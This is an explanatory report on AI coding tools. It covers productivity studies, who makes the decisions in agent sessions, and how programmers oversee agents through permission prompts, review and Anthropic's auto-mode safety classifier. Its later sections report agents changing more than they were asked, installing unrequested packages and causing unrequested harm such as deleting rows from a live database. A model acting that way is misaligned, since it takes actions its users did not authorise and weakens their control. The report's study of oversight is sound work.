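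A better test would randomly assign people to write the same program by hand, with completion alone, or with an agent. Afterwards they would look for planted errors and modify the program without AI. If completion preserves understanding, its users should do almost as well as those who wrote every line. If they mostly press Tab without reading, their results should be closer to those of the agent users.

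## How output changes across three generations of tools

Most experiments with coding agents involve a few dozen people and a set task. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) instead studies months of ordinary work, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compares inline completion ("autocomplete"), interactive agents ("sync agents") and background agents ("async agents"). Developers made more commits after adopting any of the three, but the number of releases, the versions of a program published for others to use, rose much less.

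### Comparing developers with others from a year earlier

The economists first had to determine when each person began using a tool. For completion, they used Copilot subscriptions from 2022, when completion was Copilot's only feature. For Copilot's interactive agent, they took the date of first use from Microsoft's internal records. For Claude Code, they looked for a developer's first commit to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. The use of background agents is publicly visible because they produce pull requests.

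Developers often adopt a tool at the start of a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the tool. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had not visibly adopted any of the tools. The matched developer had opened a pull request on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the 11 weeks before that pull request.

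They chose the earlier year partly because many developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 may have used it privately. Those who did avoid it may also have been less active in ways the records don't show.

For each pair, the effect of the tool is

(adopter's weekly output after ÷ before) − (match's weekly output after ÷ before)

If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9 and the match goes from 4 to 5, the effect is 9/4 − 5/4 = 1, or 100%. The calculation compares each person with their own earlier weeks, so it doesn't matter if 2025 was busier than 2024. But if activity grew faster during 2025 for reasons unrelated to the tool, that growth would still count as an effect of the tool.

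The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment heavily at first. In the week of adoption, users of interactive agents made 259% more commits, but the increase later settled at about 109%.

These figures are averages of individual percentages, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a full-time programmer. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although together they made only 11% more commits. The weighting matters because less active developers had the largest percentage increases. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active. A separate analysis divided developers into tenths by how many lines of code they had previously changed, and the top tenth changed 3% fewer lines after adoption.

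Demirer and colleagues needed another method for background agents, because nobody has agent-written commits before adopting an agent. They counted these commits as a percentage of the developer's earlier total. They attributed any change in the developer's other commits to interactive agents, which most of these developers also used. This division is an assumption, because handing routine work to a background agent could also give a developer more time to write code.

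### From lines of code to releases

The first three columns of figures show the separate effect of each kind of tool. The last column adds these effects together, as the study does for its headline results. "Projects" are the different repositories, new or existing, that a developer contributed to in a week.

| Weekly output | Completion | Interactive agents | Background agents | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
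| Lines of code changed | +228.2% | +741.3% | +658.3% | +1,627.8% |
| Files changed | +50.8% | +187.0% | +52.4% | +290.2% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +33.6% | +178.6% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +65.5% | +71.8% | +148.3% |
| Projects | +13.6% | +25.5% | +13.8% | +52.9% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | not estimated | +30.5% |

The completion figures come from people who subscribed in 2022, and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the cumulative figures don't describe people who adopted all three tools in turn.

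The best-known result is that commits rose 180% while releases rose 30%. Only the commit figure includes a separate contribution from background agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that these agents cannot release software directly. Their work can still lead a person to publish a release, and the 20.3% figure for interactive agents may already include some of that effect, since many people used both kinds of agent. Without the separate contribution from background agents, the increase still drops from 145% for commits to 30% for releases.

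The sample for releases is also much smaller. The economists could calculate a percentage change only for people whose projects had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which left 3,522 of about 14,000 completion users. The figure therefore excludes anyone who published a first program with an agent's help.

The change in releases also varied widely between tools. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users and 38% among people who adopted GitHub's background agent, but hardly changed among users of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. The tools may differ in their effects, or they may have attracted different kinds of developers.

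### Placebo tests and other checks

If output rose only because adopters were entering a busy period, it should also rise after they adopt a tool without AI. Demirer and colleagues tested this using GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, as a placebo. They also tested Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so its effect is an upper limit on how much of the AI results could come from busy periods.

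| Weekly output | Completion | Docker | GitHub Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228.2% | +182.6% | +179.1% |
| Files changed | +50.8% | +67.8% | +25.8% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +23.3% | +14.2% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +22.1% | −23.4% |
| Projects | +13.6% | +3.9% | +3.6% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +12.4% | +7.5% |

The tests strengthen the case that interactive agents increase commits. Subtracting Docker's entire effect from the agents' effect still leaves a rise of 86 percentage points, compared with only about 13 points for completion.

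Docker users had larger increases in files, pull requests and releases than users of code completion, so Demirer and colleagues' statement that the non-AI tools have much smaller effects at every stage does not hold for completion. Even the 20.3% rise in releases with interactive agents is not clearly different from Docker's 12.4%, given the uncertainty in both. The GitHub Pro figures are especially uncertain because they come from fewer than 1,200 people.

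The economists also compared their completion result, a 36% rise in commits, with the 26% gain in randomized trials at three companies. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard error of 10.3 points for that gain, so the plausible range is roughly 6% to 46%, which includes the economists' result. This agreement supports their method for completion but not for agents, which the trials did not test. METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed experts down, measured time per task rather than weekly output.

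Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits declined, then levelled off, and rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Completion users in 2022 had no major model update and showed no such rise. This suggests that better models explain the later gains with Claude Code more than practice does. Everyone in the study had adopted their tool by the end of 2025, so the results provide little evidence about the models available in late 2026.

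The study covers only public code. Using GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the economists found that their method identified just 24.2% of people who used background agents, because the rest worked only in private repositories. Among those it identified, 72.9% of agent use was public. The estimates may therefore describe these people fairly well, but not necessarily programmers inside companies, where approval rules and release schedules can differ. Much of the evidence from inside companies is self-reported. For example, O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a late-2025 survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% productivity gain.

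### Why more code does not mean as many more releases

Some of the drop may come from the units of measurement, since agents write longer code, which inflates the line count. Longer code can't explain the whole drop, because releases also rose much less than commits, and the average commit did not get smaller. Releases take time, and their number was still rising gradually months after adoption. A release with one small fix also counts the same as one with ten new features, so developers may have delivered more in each release.

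Demirer and colleagues emphasise another explanation: people still have to do much of the work between writing code and publishing it. Their model has six stages, in the same order as the rows of the results table. Each stage after the first requires further work by people or AI tools, such as checking a change or fitting it into the project.

Completion helps only with the first stage, by making each hour of writing code more productive. The economists call this augmentation. An interactive agent writes code and edits files under a person's supervision, and helps prepare commits and pull requests. A background agent can automate every stage through the pull request, but people still handle the last two stages.

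Automation is only partial if someone has to review what the AI produces. In the model, the useful output of a partly automated stage is

min(*a*, *φh*)

which means the smaller of the two quantities. Here *a* is the amount the AI produces, *h* is the time people spend reviewing it, and *φ* is the amount they can review per hour. Suppose a developer has two hours a day for review and can check three pull requests an hour. If an agent opens 20 pull requests a day, only six are useful that day, and opening 200 would not change that.

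### What happens when AI output triples

The model also describes how the output of one stage combines with the work at the next. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If *σ* is above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for limited review. As *σ* approaches zero, code and review must be combined in fixed proportions, and extra code is useless without extra review.

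Suppose the output of the earlier stage grows by a factor *A* while human work at the next stage stays the same. Total output then grows by the factor

*G* = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The weight *θ* shows how strongly the result depends on the earlier stage. Take an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, so that *θ* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −3. If agents triple the number of changes ready for review, the result is

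*G* = [0.5 × 3⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Total output rises by about 24%. If AI output is unlimited, the first term disappears and

*G* = 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Even unlimited AI output therefore raises the total by only about 26%, because human work limits the total. If the team triples its AI output and doubles its review capacity, total output becomes about 2.3 times as large as before.

Equal weights make the calculation easy to follow, but the economists obtained *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25 when they fitted the model to the completion data. With these values and the measured 228% rise in lines, the model predicts increases of about 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. The predictions are close to the measured effects except for pull requests, which rose by only 11%.

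The model predicts that if interactive agents only produced more lines of code, their 741% increase in lines would lead to about 9% more releases, hardly more than it predicts for completion, but the measured increase was 20%. Similarly, background agents produced far more pull requests than their effect on lines alone would predict. Both results are consistent with agents also helping at later stages.

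The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate, which Demirer and colleagues obtained by choosing two values to fit five results. They describe the exercise as suggestive. Docker writes no code, yet its effects also shrink between lines of code and releases, so some of the decline may come from how these measures behave rather than from a shortage of human work. The formula also holds human effort fixed, but a developer who spends less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it.

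### More apps but little more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so the economists also examined Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. Apple's store changed most, gaining 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, although growth began before agents became common. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years but recovered from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to 60,000. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

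For the three larger stores, Demirer and colleagues totaled the use of each month's new apps over the apps' first three months. They measured use by downloads for Android and Chrome, and by ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads. Total use stayed roughly level for new Apple and Android apps and continued to fall for new Chrome extensions. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

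Later figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower show the same pattern. The App Store gained about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026). *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the half-year figure was twice that of the first half of 2025, but that downloads rose by only 2%.

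The new apps may be worse, or people may not find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and the store figures have no comparison group to show how many of the apps exist because of AI. An app made for a family or a small club can be very useful to those people and never receive ten ratings, so Demirer and colleagues go too far when they argue that the data rule out large benefits to users from a wider choice of apps.

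Downloads, ratings and the GitHub figures don't measure whether the code is well made. According to *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), autonomous agents sped up work meaningfully only in projects new to AI, but led to more complex code and more warnings from automated checks in all settings. Such code can require more human work later, which a count of this month's releases does not include.

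### Pressure on the people who review

As AI writes more of the code, people spend a larger share of their work deciding what to accept and when to release it. Alfonso Graziano, an engineer at the software company Nearform, told LeadDev that AI can change which steps hold up work. Review and release often limit output, but they also give people control, because people can still stop a background agent's mistake at these steps before it reaches users.

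The agent may need only minutes to add the retry limit to `fetch_page`, but a reviewer still has to check the functions that call it. If agents deliver three such changes in the time one used to take, the reviewer can spend three times as long on review, let two changes wait, or check each one less carefully.

Companies can relieve this pressure without giving up control. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises them to use smaller teams and move people and money towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. More time for review would preserve human control, but a smaller team may have fewer people who know the code well enough to question a change. Better agents could also help by producing changes that are easier to check.

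In the model, AI output is worth nothing until someone has reviewed it. In practice, a developer can often merge a pull request without reading it and still have it count as finished work. In the example with equal weights, going from triple to unlimited AI output adds less than two percentage points to the total, while doubling review capacity adds more than 100. A manager who looks only at output therefore has a strong reason to speed up review. A team can double the number of changes it reviews by doubling its reviewers' hours or by halving the time they spend on each change, and a count of releases won't show which.

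## Who makes the decisions in recorded sessions

Most of the decisions in a code change come while a programmer and a model are producing it, although reviewers can still reject the finished change. Researchers have studied these decisions by watching programmers work, by asking them to label recordings of their own sessions and, more recently, by using language models to read transcripts of agent sessions.

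### What completion users did

Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers use Copilot when it offered only completions. They saw two ways of working, which they call acceleration and exploration. In acceleration, the programmer knows what to write and uses Copilot to write it faster. One participant typed `client_conn.se` and immediately accepted `client_conn.send_message()`. In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to look for an approach, often by describing the goal in a comment and comparing several suggestions. Copilot helps form the plan in exploration, so completion models were already influencing planning decisions in 2022.

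The participants spent 248.6 minutes exploring and 104.7 minutes accelerating, so exploration took about 70% of the time they spent interacting with Copilot. The share may be lower in ordinary work, because the researchers designed some tasks around unfamiliar libraries, and participants who used a programming language professionally spent more time accelerating than the others.

Even while exploring, programmers often kept control of the details. One accepted a 15-line suggestion for its structure and deleted the contents of each branch. But a suggestion could also include a decision the programmer had not considered. In a chat program task, Copilot added a check that two clients were distinct. One participant said they would probably have forgotten this check at first.

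*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured how programmers spent their time while using Copilot for code completion. After a short programming task, 21 people watched a recording of their session and labelled each stretch with one of 12 activities. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, and writing new code took 14.1%. All the activities that involved Copilot, including waiting for suggestions and editing them, took 51.5%.

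The participants also labelled 61 moments when they pressed Tab to accept a suggestion without fully checking it, planning to check it later and decide then whether to keep it. They edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

The study used assigned tasks that took about 12 minutes on average, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used Copilot. It measured time and acceptance, not who made which decisions.

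Chen and colleagues later compared Copilot and OpenHands and suggested that agents help more clearly with exploration than with acceleration. If so, agents may influence planning even more than completion did.

### Counting decisions in agent sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions and execution decisions. It then attributed each one to the user or to Claude, which gives two figures for every session:

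user's planning share = (planning decisions by the user) / (all planning decisions)

user's execution share = (execution decisions by the user) / (all execution decisions)

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

The agent's work on `fetch_page` shows how such a count might work:

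| Decision | Kind | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Allow three attempts | Planning | Programmer |
| Add a test | Planning | Programmer |
| Raise an error after the last failure | Planning | Agent |
| Use a `for` loop | Execution | Agent |
| Make every download fail in the test | Execution | Agent |
| Run only the new test | Execution | Agent |

The programmer made two of the three planning decisions, or 67%, and none of the execution decisions. The agent also stopped without checking whether the functions that call `fetch_page` could handle the error. If the classifier lists this as a planning decision about what counts as finished, the programmer's planning share falls to 50%. The shares depend on which choices the classifier includes and how finely it divides them. They also give every decision the same weight.

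A typical session had about four turns. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Anthropic checked some of the classifier's other labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports the labels for types of work, but the records cannot confirm who made a decision. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake. The company sells the tool it studied. It also left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and probably involves fewer decisions by people.

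Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for inline completion, so the 70% and 20% figures can't show whether people make more of the decisions with completion or with an agent. Decisions would also be harder to attribute with completion. An agent's user has to put a request into words, but a completion user may never state their plan, so a record of accepted suggestions can't show who made the plan.

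### Expertise and occupation

The same study rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The classifier based each rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating measures expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce.

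A session counted as a verified success if the classifier classified the user's aim as achieved and detected firm evidence of this, such as passing tests or a matching commit. A session counted as troubled if it contained clear evidence of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts.

| Measure | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
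| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Much of the difference in actions per prompt seems to come from other factors, such as the kind of work and the model. After Anthropic controlled for these, each step up the scale from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. Over all four steps, this compounds to about 41% more, much less than the difference between 5 and 12 actions.

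The number of actions per prompt is a poor measure of who is in charge, because it rises both when an expert gives precise directions that the agent can follow for a long time and when a user leaves the planning to Claude.

Knowing the subject may well help people direct an agent, but the data can't prove that it caused the higher success rates. The classifiers rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may make a user appear more expert. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seemed to bring most of the benefit.

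Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software workers, but this may be because they were more likely to tell Claude they had got what they wanted, which counted as evidence of success. The classifier could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards, so a lawyer's script could count as a success even if nobody could maintain it.

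### How experienced developers plan and supervise

These averages do not show how people plan or how they handle the decisions they leave to the agent. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) examined both by observing 13 developers and analysing survey responses from 99 others between August and October. All had at least three years of professional experience.

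Each of the 13 developers worked for 45 minutes on a task of their own choice. Of these, 11 were building new features, and all 11 controlled the design. Eight wrote a plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it.

They then gave the agent small parts of the work. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never had the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across all 13 developers was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer wanted users of a program to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. In the prompt, the developer specified which keys users would press and where the score would appear, listed three steps, and told the agent to do only the first. A single step can require several actions, so the median of 1.8 steps does not conflict with Anthropic's average of ten actions.

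Some newer tools build in this kind of planning. *Waypoint* (2026) describes how GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro divide a plan into a specification, a technical plan and a task list, and have the developer review each document before the agent writes the next.

How closely the developers supervised the agent depended on how well they knew the subject. Nine who worked within their expertise carefully reviewed every change. Three who worked on unfamiliar tasks did not always read the code, but they monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output. Two of these three rejected extra packages that the agent tried to install. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program.

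A count of decisions can leave out control exercised through review, as the nine careful reviewers show. If a developer reads a loop that Claude wrote, finds it sound and keeps it, the developer has controlled the result. But Anthropic's classifier would probably still attribute the choice of loop to Claude, because Claude proposed it. A user who makes a small share of the execution decisions may therefore be controlling the work closely or not reviewing it at all.

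In the survey, 50 of the 99 respondents mentioned driving the requirements or the design themselves. On average, they said they had to change the agent's code about half the time. They largely agreed that agents could follow well-defined plans; 28 considered this suitable work for an agent and two did not. They disagreed about high-level planning, which 13 considered suitable and 23 unsuitable. Some of those who used agents for planning wanted a partner to question their ideas, and none said that an agent could replace human judgement.

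The paper's title overstates what this evidence can support. Huang and colleagues recruited the survey respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of the people they invited replied. The developers they observed may also have worked more carefully because researchers were watching. The study shows that experienced developers could use agents without giving up control of the design, but not how many normally work this way.

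In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 agent users in August and September 2026 about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. In planning, 34% of respondents gave agents high autonomy, the lowest share for any activity, compared with 53% in testing. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that people keep more control of planning than of execution.

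However, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. An average division of labour may therefore describe few programmers well.

The respondents' most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). This suggests that people step in mainly to keep the agent to their plan. But both surveys rely on self-report, and the experts in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

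### Decisions made during the conversation

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from public repositories whose developers had chosen to record and share them. The recording software also tracked which committed lines came from the agent and which from a person. The agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions. In 25.0%, people wrote all of it and used the agent for other help, such as explanations. Both contributed code in the remaining 33.9%.

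A language model then sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who kept the same goal and corrected the agent's work in detail. This type was also the most common in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, at 36.7%. The nitpickers in those sessions wrote almost none of the code but still made many decisions about it. The developers were early adopters and a model also assigned the user types, which limits the findings, but the data comes from researchers outside the company that makes the agent.

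Agents rarely asked their users to make decisions. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, although 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Users instead tended to correct the agent afterwards. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions in Cursor and Copilot, which found that developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went.

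Figures from Cursor fit this pattern. In June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with its background agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. People merged 67% of the pull requests from the one-turn conversations and 59% of those from the longest. Multiplying these rates suggests that, very roughly, 22% of the one-turn conversations and at least 47% of the longest produced a merged change.

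Longer conversations may produce more merged changes because users add requirements and correct mistakes, but comparing conversations by length can't establish that another message would help. A one-turn conversation may contain only a question, and people may give up early on tasks that are going badly. The number of turns also doesn't show who made the decisions, since "continue" and a detailed change to the design each count as one turn.

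### Whether deciding what to build is enough

When a programmer makes the planning decisions and an agent carries them out, the best argument for calling the programmer the author is a comparison with compilers. A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers rarely choose or read those instructions, but nobody calls the compiler the author. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, saying that AI tools could further programming languages' old aim of letting people express a program in terms closer to human thought.

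People also influence execution decisions they do not make directly. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) found that agents follow a repository's existing code rather than their own usual choices, and that nearby code can matter more than how often a pattern appears elsewhere. If the function next to `fetch_page` waits one second between attempts, the agent may copy the wait. A classifier could attribute that decision to the agent even though a programmer made it years earlier.

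The comparison with compilers fails where the request leaves the program's behaviour open. The code for `fetch_page` already specifies what happens after the third failure, so two correct compilers should produce versions that behave the same way. But given the same written request, one agent may write a version that raises an error and another may write one that returns `None`. Both versions satisfy the request, so the request alone can't make the programmer the author of that choice.

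Approving a plan does not always solve this problem. Kasibatla and colleagues imagine a programmer, Nikos, who asks an agent to control who can see what on a website for reviewing conference papers. The agent's plan hides the reviewers' names from the authors but lets the reviewers see the authors' names. This choice is buried in a long document, and Nikos approves it without noticing that he could have hidden both sets of names. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Konrad and colleagues that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews.

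Kasibatla and colleagues built a tool, Aporia, to make such choices explicit. It shows the programmer yes-or-no questions about the design, keeps the answers in an editable list, and writes tests for each answer. In a study with 14 programmers, participants' understanding of their program matched the code more closely with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent. The study was small, but it suggests that agents can leave more decisions to people without making them write the code.

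Another objection to treating planning as enough for authorship is that people would not normally say a bank's managers wrote a payment system just because they decided what it must do. Those decisions do not show that the managers understand the program, and the comprehension experiments found that people who direct an agent may not understand the result either.

Someone who decides what to build is therefore the author of the idea and of the behaviour they specified. To be the author of the rest of the program, they also need to find the agent's important choices and knowingly accept or change them, as the nine careful reviewers tried to do. These can include details of execution as well as planning, because both can change what a program does. For example, if `fetch_page` doesn't wait between attempts, thousands of copies retrying at once can overload a server that is already failing.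 One programmer might consider this risk and decide that no wait is needed, while another never thinks about it. Their transcripts could be identical if neither mentions it to the agent, even though only the first programmer made the decision.

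## Whether people check what agents do

A programmer has to check an agent's choices to adopt them knowingly. An inline completion never enters the file if the programmer ignores it, but an unwatched agent keeps editing files and running commands until it finishes, reaches a limit or has to ask for permission.

Similar buttons can hide this difference. In Cursor's agent mode, the agent writes its edits straight into the files, and the editor then highlights them for the programmer to keep or reject each one. Cursor's support staff explained this in *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode* to Akrm_Al-Hakimi, who had assumed that the "Ask Every Time" setting covered edits. It covers only terminal commands and calls to certain outside tools. In Antigravity, Google's editor for working with agents, edits that the user neither accepts nor rejects are also already in the file and will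 go into the next commit, as the user ivan_terrible pointed out in *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*.

Programmers can check an agent's work at five points:

| Point of control | What a programmer might do in the `fetch_page` task | If the programmer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Ask for a wait between attempts | The agent waits |
| Permission prompt | Allow or refuse the command that runs the new test | The agent waits |
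| Interruption | Stop the agent when it starts rewriting the callers | The agent continues |
| Final review | Read the changed lines | A pull request waits, but edits made directly to files stay there |
| Undoing | Reverse the commit | The change stays |

Plan approval and permission prompts both make the agent wait for a person's answer. They seem to offer the most protection for that reason, but someone who wants the work to continue has a reason to say yes, and permission prompts can appear dozens of times a day.

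### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

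Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to continue for 750 sessions.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they step in with corrections or context in only about 3% of turns (0.32 × 9%). The records don't show which uninterrupted turns a programmer watched and found acceptable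 and which nobody watched.

Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in the autumn. People also seem to supervise agents less on harder work. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents its customers had built and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

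An agent can also stop to ask a question, which lets the programmer make a decision without watching constantly. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found requests for clarification in only about 3% of Claude Code turns. The two studies covered different users and may have defined questions differently. In Anthropic's sample, more than a third of Claude's stops offered a choice between approaches, which does not necessarily mean that the request was unclear.

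### One dangerous command among many safe ones

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because someone who reads every command closely would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 were safe. To find out whether people read the prompts, researchers need to know how often users approve dangerous commands.

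Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

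Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. With a sample this large, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. Testers also refused less often as prompts accumulated, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the false prompt, so testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue.

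The setting could bias the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish, which would make them less careful than a programmer whose company's data was at risk. But they also knew that someone was judging their work, which would make them more careful. The result shows that people can approve a command without paying much attention to it, but it doesn't establish that working programmers would miss 86% of dangerous commands.

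The settings people choose suggest that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent do almost anything Python can do. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

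### An automated check becomes the default

Anthropic used these findings to justify auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. The classifier examines each action, tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and lets the rest proceed without a prompt. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

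From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans used auto mode by default. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Cursor built a similar check. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent its reasons so that the agent can try a safer action without interrupting the user.

In the test with paid participants, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

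Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change because it sells Claude Code, and agents that need fewer approvals can do more work. It reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests. The test results could still be right, but the company designed the test, chose the dangerous commands and published the results alongside the product change they support.

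In auto mode, programmers also no longer get a prompt for each command, which at least showed them the order of the work. The classifier checks for dangerous actions, and making `fetch_page` return `None` after the third failure isn't dangerous. Programmers who want to make that choice themselves have to do so in the plan or notice it in the finished code. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

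### What Cursor counts as a manual step

Figures from Cursor suggest that people are also skipping the final check. In its usage report for spring 2026, the share of agent changes that developers committed without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% within about a month. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, took this to mean that around 40% of developers no longer personally check the code.

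The figure doesn't support that reading, because it measures the share of changes, not the share of developers. According to Gergely's own summary, the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines a week, while the top 1% generate 30,000 to 40,000. If 99 developers generate 700 lines each and one generates 35,000, that one developer generates about a third of all the lines. If only that developer stops approving changes by hand, the share of lines committed without manual approval rises from zero to about a third, while the other 99 work as before.

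A missing click also doesn't mean that nobody read the code. Many programmers review changes in Git, the program that records commits, where they can see every changed line. In a discussion on Cursor's forum, leoing (2025) complained about having to press "Keep all" despite always reviewing changes in Git. Another user never pressed it, because committing accepted the edits automatically.

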